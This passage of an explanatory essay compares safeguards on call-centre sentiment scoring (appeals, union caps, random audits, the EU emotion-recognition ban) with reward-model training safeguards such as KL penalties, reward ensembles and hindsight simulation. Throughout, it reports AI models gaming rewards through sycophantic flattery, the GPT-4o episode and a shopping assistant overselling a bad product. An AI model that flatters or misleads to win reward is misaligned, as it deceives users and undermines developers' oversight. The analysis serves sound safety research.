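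The equivalent safeguard in model training is to keep an affect score out of the reward. A developer can use the score to find conversations for people to read, without training the model to raise it. The developer then gives up an inexpensive training signal. Repeatedly choosing whichever version of the model scores best also brings back some of the optimization pressure on the score.

### Letting workers see and contest scores

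A worker who was on the call may know that the caller was joking, or that the software swapped the speakers. To use that knowledge, the worker needs to see the score and the reason for it, and to reach a manager who can change it. In their British interviews, Pannini and Benassi found that feelings about sentiment tools were less negative where workers could easily challenge scores. Employers who allow appeals may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

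Appeals mostly correct scores that are too low, because few workers will contest one that is too high. Suppose the software scores 50 of a worker's 1,000 calls 20 points too low and another 50 calls 20 points too high. The errors cancel out in the average. If the worker successfully appeals all the low scores, the average ends up one point too high. That small bias is acceptable for the sake of treating people fairly, but it means that appeals can't replace an independent check of the software. Appeals also take time. If 100 workers each contest two calls a month and each review takes 15 minutes, managers spend 50 hours a month on reviews.

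A model in training can't report a scoring mistake, so somebody has to read its replies and check the scores. The reader should start with the highest-scoring replies, since training makes replies like them more common. In the Echo-N1 experiment, a judge model passed a reply containing "you, my hero, you, my light" as human, a mistake almost any reader would have spotted. A fluent but wrong answer about a pension is harder to spot and may need an expert to check it.

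### Agreements that limit discipline

Unions can turn an employer's promise about monitoring into a rule the union can enforce. One American agreement that O'Brady and Doellgast quote requires managers to tell workers about individual monitoring on the day it happens and give feedback by the end of that day. It allows discipline as a result of monitoring only if coaching has failed or the matter is serious, such as fraud or gross abuse of a customer. Another lets managers use at most eight monitored calls a month for purposes that could lead to discipline.

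Caps like this matter more when software transcribes every call. Suppose a worker takes 12,000 calls a year and makes a punishable mistake in 1% of them. A year of transcripts would contain about 120 mistakes, while a random sample of eight calls a month would contain about one. O'Brady told Isaacs that managers can now search transcripts for every error by a worker they want to dismiss, and that arbitrators often don't recognise this as targeting. An appeal wouldn't help much, because the errors are real. A cap helps only if the manager can't choose the worst eight calls, and one union agreement forbids keyword searches.

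Agreements need enforcing. One union official complained to O'Brady and Doellgast that managers exploited words such as "could" and "may". Stewards responded to unfair discipline by demanding the company's records and filing grievances, which takes time on both sides.

Studies in several countries suggest that workers' influence changes how managers use monitoring. O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025) compared telecoms call centres in Canada, the United States and Germany, and found that a strong collective voice for workers limited intensive monitoring and discipline and supported coaching. Doellgast and Marsden (2018) report that job security and workers' participation rights shaped managers' choices at four firms in Britain, France, Denmark and Germany. These findings are about management and provide only indirect evidence about whether callers get better service.

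Model training has no close counterpart to a grievance process. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, but nobody can file a grievance if it breaks that promise.

### Outcomes the software never sees

A company can check whether pleasant calls solved anything by counting repeat calls and upheld complaints, or by surveying callers a couple of weeks later. It should choose the calls at random, and nobody's pay should depend on the results.

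Random selection matters because the scoring software can't identify the bad calls it misses. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 calls as bad, and half of those are. Another 475 bad calls are among the 9,500 it did not flag. A manager who reviews only flagged calls will never find them. In a random sample of 400 calls, about 380 will be unflagged, and about 19 of those will be bad. Choosing survey recipients at random also stops workers from sending surveys only to contented callers, although some people still won't answer.

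If the outcome affects pay, workers have a reason to manipulate it too, for example by telling callers to wait a fortnight before ringing again. One worker told O'Brady and Doellgast that any further call from the same customer within 30 days counted against her appraisal, even if it was about an unrelated matter. Such a count is an unfair measure of one worker, but it does less harm as a check on the whole call centre, provided unrelated calls are about equally common in the periods the company compares.

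One of the American agreements already contains something close to an audit sample. It lets the employer sample calls to study the process but not use them to evaluate or discipline anybody.

Audits take more work than automatic scoring. Reviewing 400 calls at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, and if about 7% of the calls are bad, the estimate of that share has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect that the software has become much worse, but the review takes far too long to repeat for every worker. Upheld complaints take less work to count but are rarer. If one call in 2,000 leads to an upheld complaint, a worker with 12,000 calls a year would expect six, and could easily get three or nine by chance.

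For AI models, the equivalent is held-out human evaluation, in which people judge replies and the developer keeps their judgements out of training. The evaluation has to measure something different from the reward. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update measured users' approval, which was also part of the reward, so it did little to reveal the problem. An evaluation also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. If 20 versions are equally good, luck alone will make the top scorer look about 1.9 standard errors better than average. Developers therefore need a fresh sample for the final choice.

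### Keeping a model near its starting point

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its original behaviour. Training then maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each reply is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β).

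Suppose a model begins by giving an honest reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery one point higher:

| Penalty (β) | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

The penalty limits flattery, but it would limit a truly better reply in the same way. A cap on how much of a worker's bonus depends on tone has a similar trade-off. In Yu's example with strategic callers, capping the weight on tone also worked better than using a weaker detector.

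Developers shouldn't rely on this limit alone. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that the safe distance depends on how much preference data developers have. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* also lost accuracy while it was still very close to its starting point. A test of correct answers revealed the loss, which only an extremely tight distance limit would have prevented.

### Using several reward models

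A developer can score each reply with several reward models and train on a cautious combination of the scores, such as the minimum. Suppose three models give a flattering reply 9, 8 and 2, and each gives an honest reply 6. The flattering reply has the higher average, 6.3 to 6, but the honest reply has the higher minimum, 6 to 2. Running several models takes more computing than running one, and when the minimum is used, one model's mistake can give an unusual but excellent reply a low score.

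It also fails if the models make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models often shared errors. Zhang and colleagues' check with judges from three developers would also miss errors that the judges share.

A call centre can ask several people to reassess a disputed call, as Thistle did. If they all use the same scorecard, they may agree and still be wrong about what the caller needed.

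### Rewarding later benefit

The most direct way to avoid rewarding a passing feeling is to wait until people know how things turned out, but this is slow, and many users never report back. *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested a shortcut in which evaluators see a simulation of what happens after the conversation before they give their rating. In an ordinary rating, a shopping assistant can score well by making a bad product sound good. It scores much lower for this when the evaluator has already seen the customer discover the truth.

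In a user study, models trained this way helped people achieve their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings, and left them more satisfied. This is encouraging because the people were real, even though the training outcomes were simulated. But a shopper finds out fairly soon whether a product has the promised feature, and it is much harder to simulate what happens to somebody's marriage after a chatbot tells them they were right. Any mistake in that simulation would become part of the reward.

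### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is the main guide to what the ban means, though courts don't have to follow it.

In one of the Commission's examples, call centres can't use webcams or voice recognition to track workers' emotions. They can use emotion recognition for a worker's personal training, but only if HR staff don't get the results and the results can't affect assessment, promotion or anything else in the working relationship. So whether a voice-analysis system is legal can depend on whether it is used for coaching or to set pay.

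The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, and the therapeutic exception requires a certified medical device. An employer can't use either to monitor general stress levels or look for signs of burnout.

The ban doesn't cover every measurement of a voice. Software may detect that a worker has raised their voice, but it may not infer from this that they are angry. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so a picture of a coffee cup shown to a worker who sounds tired, like the one in MetLife's software, might be lawful in Europe. A warning that the worker sounded annoyed probably wouldn't be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act leaves unclear whether the ban covers moods and intentions, which could tempt vendors to rename what they sell.

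The ban covers only workplaces and education, so callers get less protection. A call centre can analyse customers' voices for anger, for example to help workers cope with angry callers. This leaves a gap, because an employer could score the caller's voice and use the result to judge the worker without inferring the worker's emotions. The ban also doesn't stop a developer from training a consumer chatbot on its users' feelings.

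Other parts of the Act should eventually cover some of this gap, because they treat AI that evaluates workers as high-risk and impose duties such as human oversight. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, while leaving the start date of the emotion ban unchanged. It also exempts private companies' high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. A call centre that installs a scoring system in 2027 may therefore avoid the oversight duties for years, though not the ban.

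Britain has no equivalent law. The British representatives who spoke to Pannini and Benassi said that employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software.

### Does the ban move scoring to text?

The ban gives employers a reason to score words instead of voices. The European Commission interprets it as covering only emotion inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a voice or a way of typing. The ban's wording doesn't include this limit, which the Commission takes from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Its guidelines exclude software that infers emotion from written text, but include software that infers it from the rhythm of typing.

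The legal status of call transcripts is less clear, because the Commission's example of text is a written article. *EU AI Act Shock*, from the trade publication UC Today, treats the analysis of support tickets and chat logs as lawful. *Hot Take*, from the vendor Blueskeye, argues that a transcript is biometric data because it preserves how a person behaves when speaking. That argument would make almost anything people say biometric, so regulators may well reject it, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

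No published study seems to have compared what call centres scored before and after the ban. A shift towards text was likely anyway, because language models can complete a whole checklist from a transcript. Researchers could separate the ban's effect from that of language models by comparing how the same vendors' customers use the software in the EU and in Britain.

If scoring moves to text, employers lose fairly little. In Michael and colleagues' test on real calls, the best model was only slightly better at detecting frustration from audio than from transcripts. Workers gain some privacy, and the software can no longer mark them down for a flat voice. But the score still depends on accurate transcription, can still misread a dialect, and puts the same pressure as before on workers whose bonuses depend on it. Warm phrases also become an even easier way to raise the score.

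### Failures that none of these catches

All of these safeguards leave the organisation's goal unexamined. If a legal-services company wants its staff to sell more to bereaved callers, an accurate score, a fair appeal and a careful audit could all help it do that. Unions can object on behalf of workers, but callers usually have no one to represent them.

Checks on outcomes also miss people who never report a bad outcome. A caller who gives up after wrong advice doesn't ring back, and a caller who believes the advice has no reason to complain until the pension fails to pay out, perhaps 20 years later. Someone flattered by a chatbot about a quarrel may still be grateful a year later and say so in a delayed survey. An expert who reads the conversation might notice the problem, but usually sees only one side of the quarrel.
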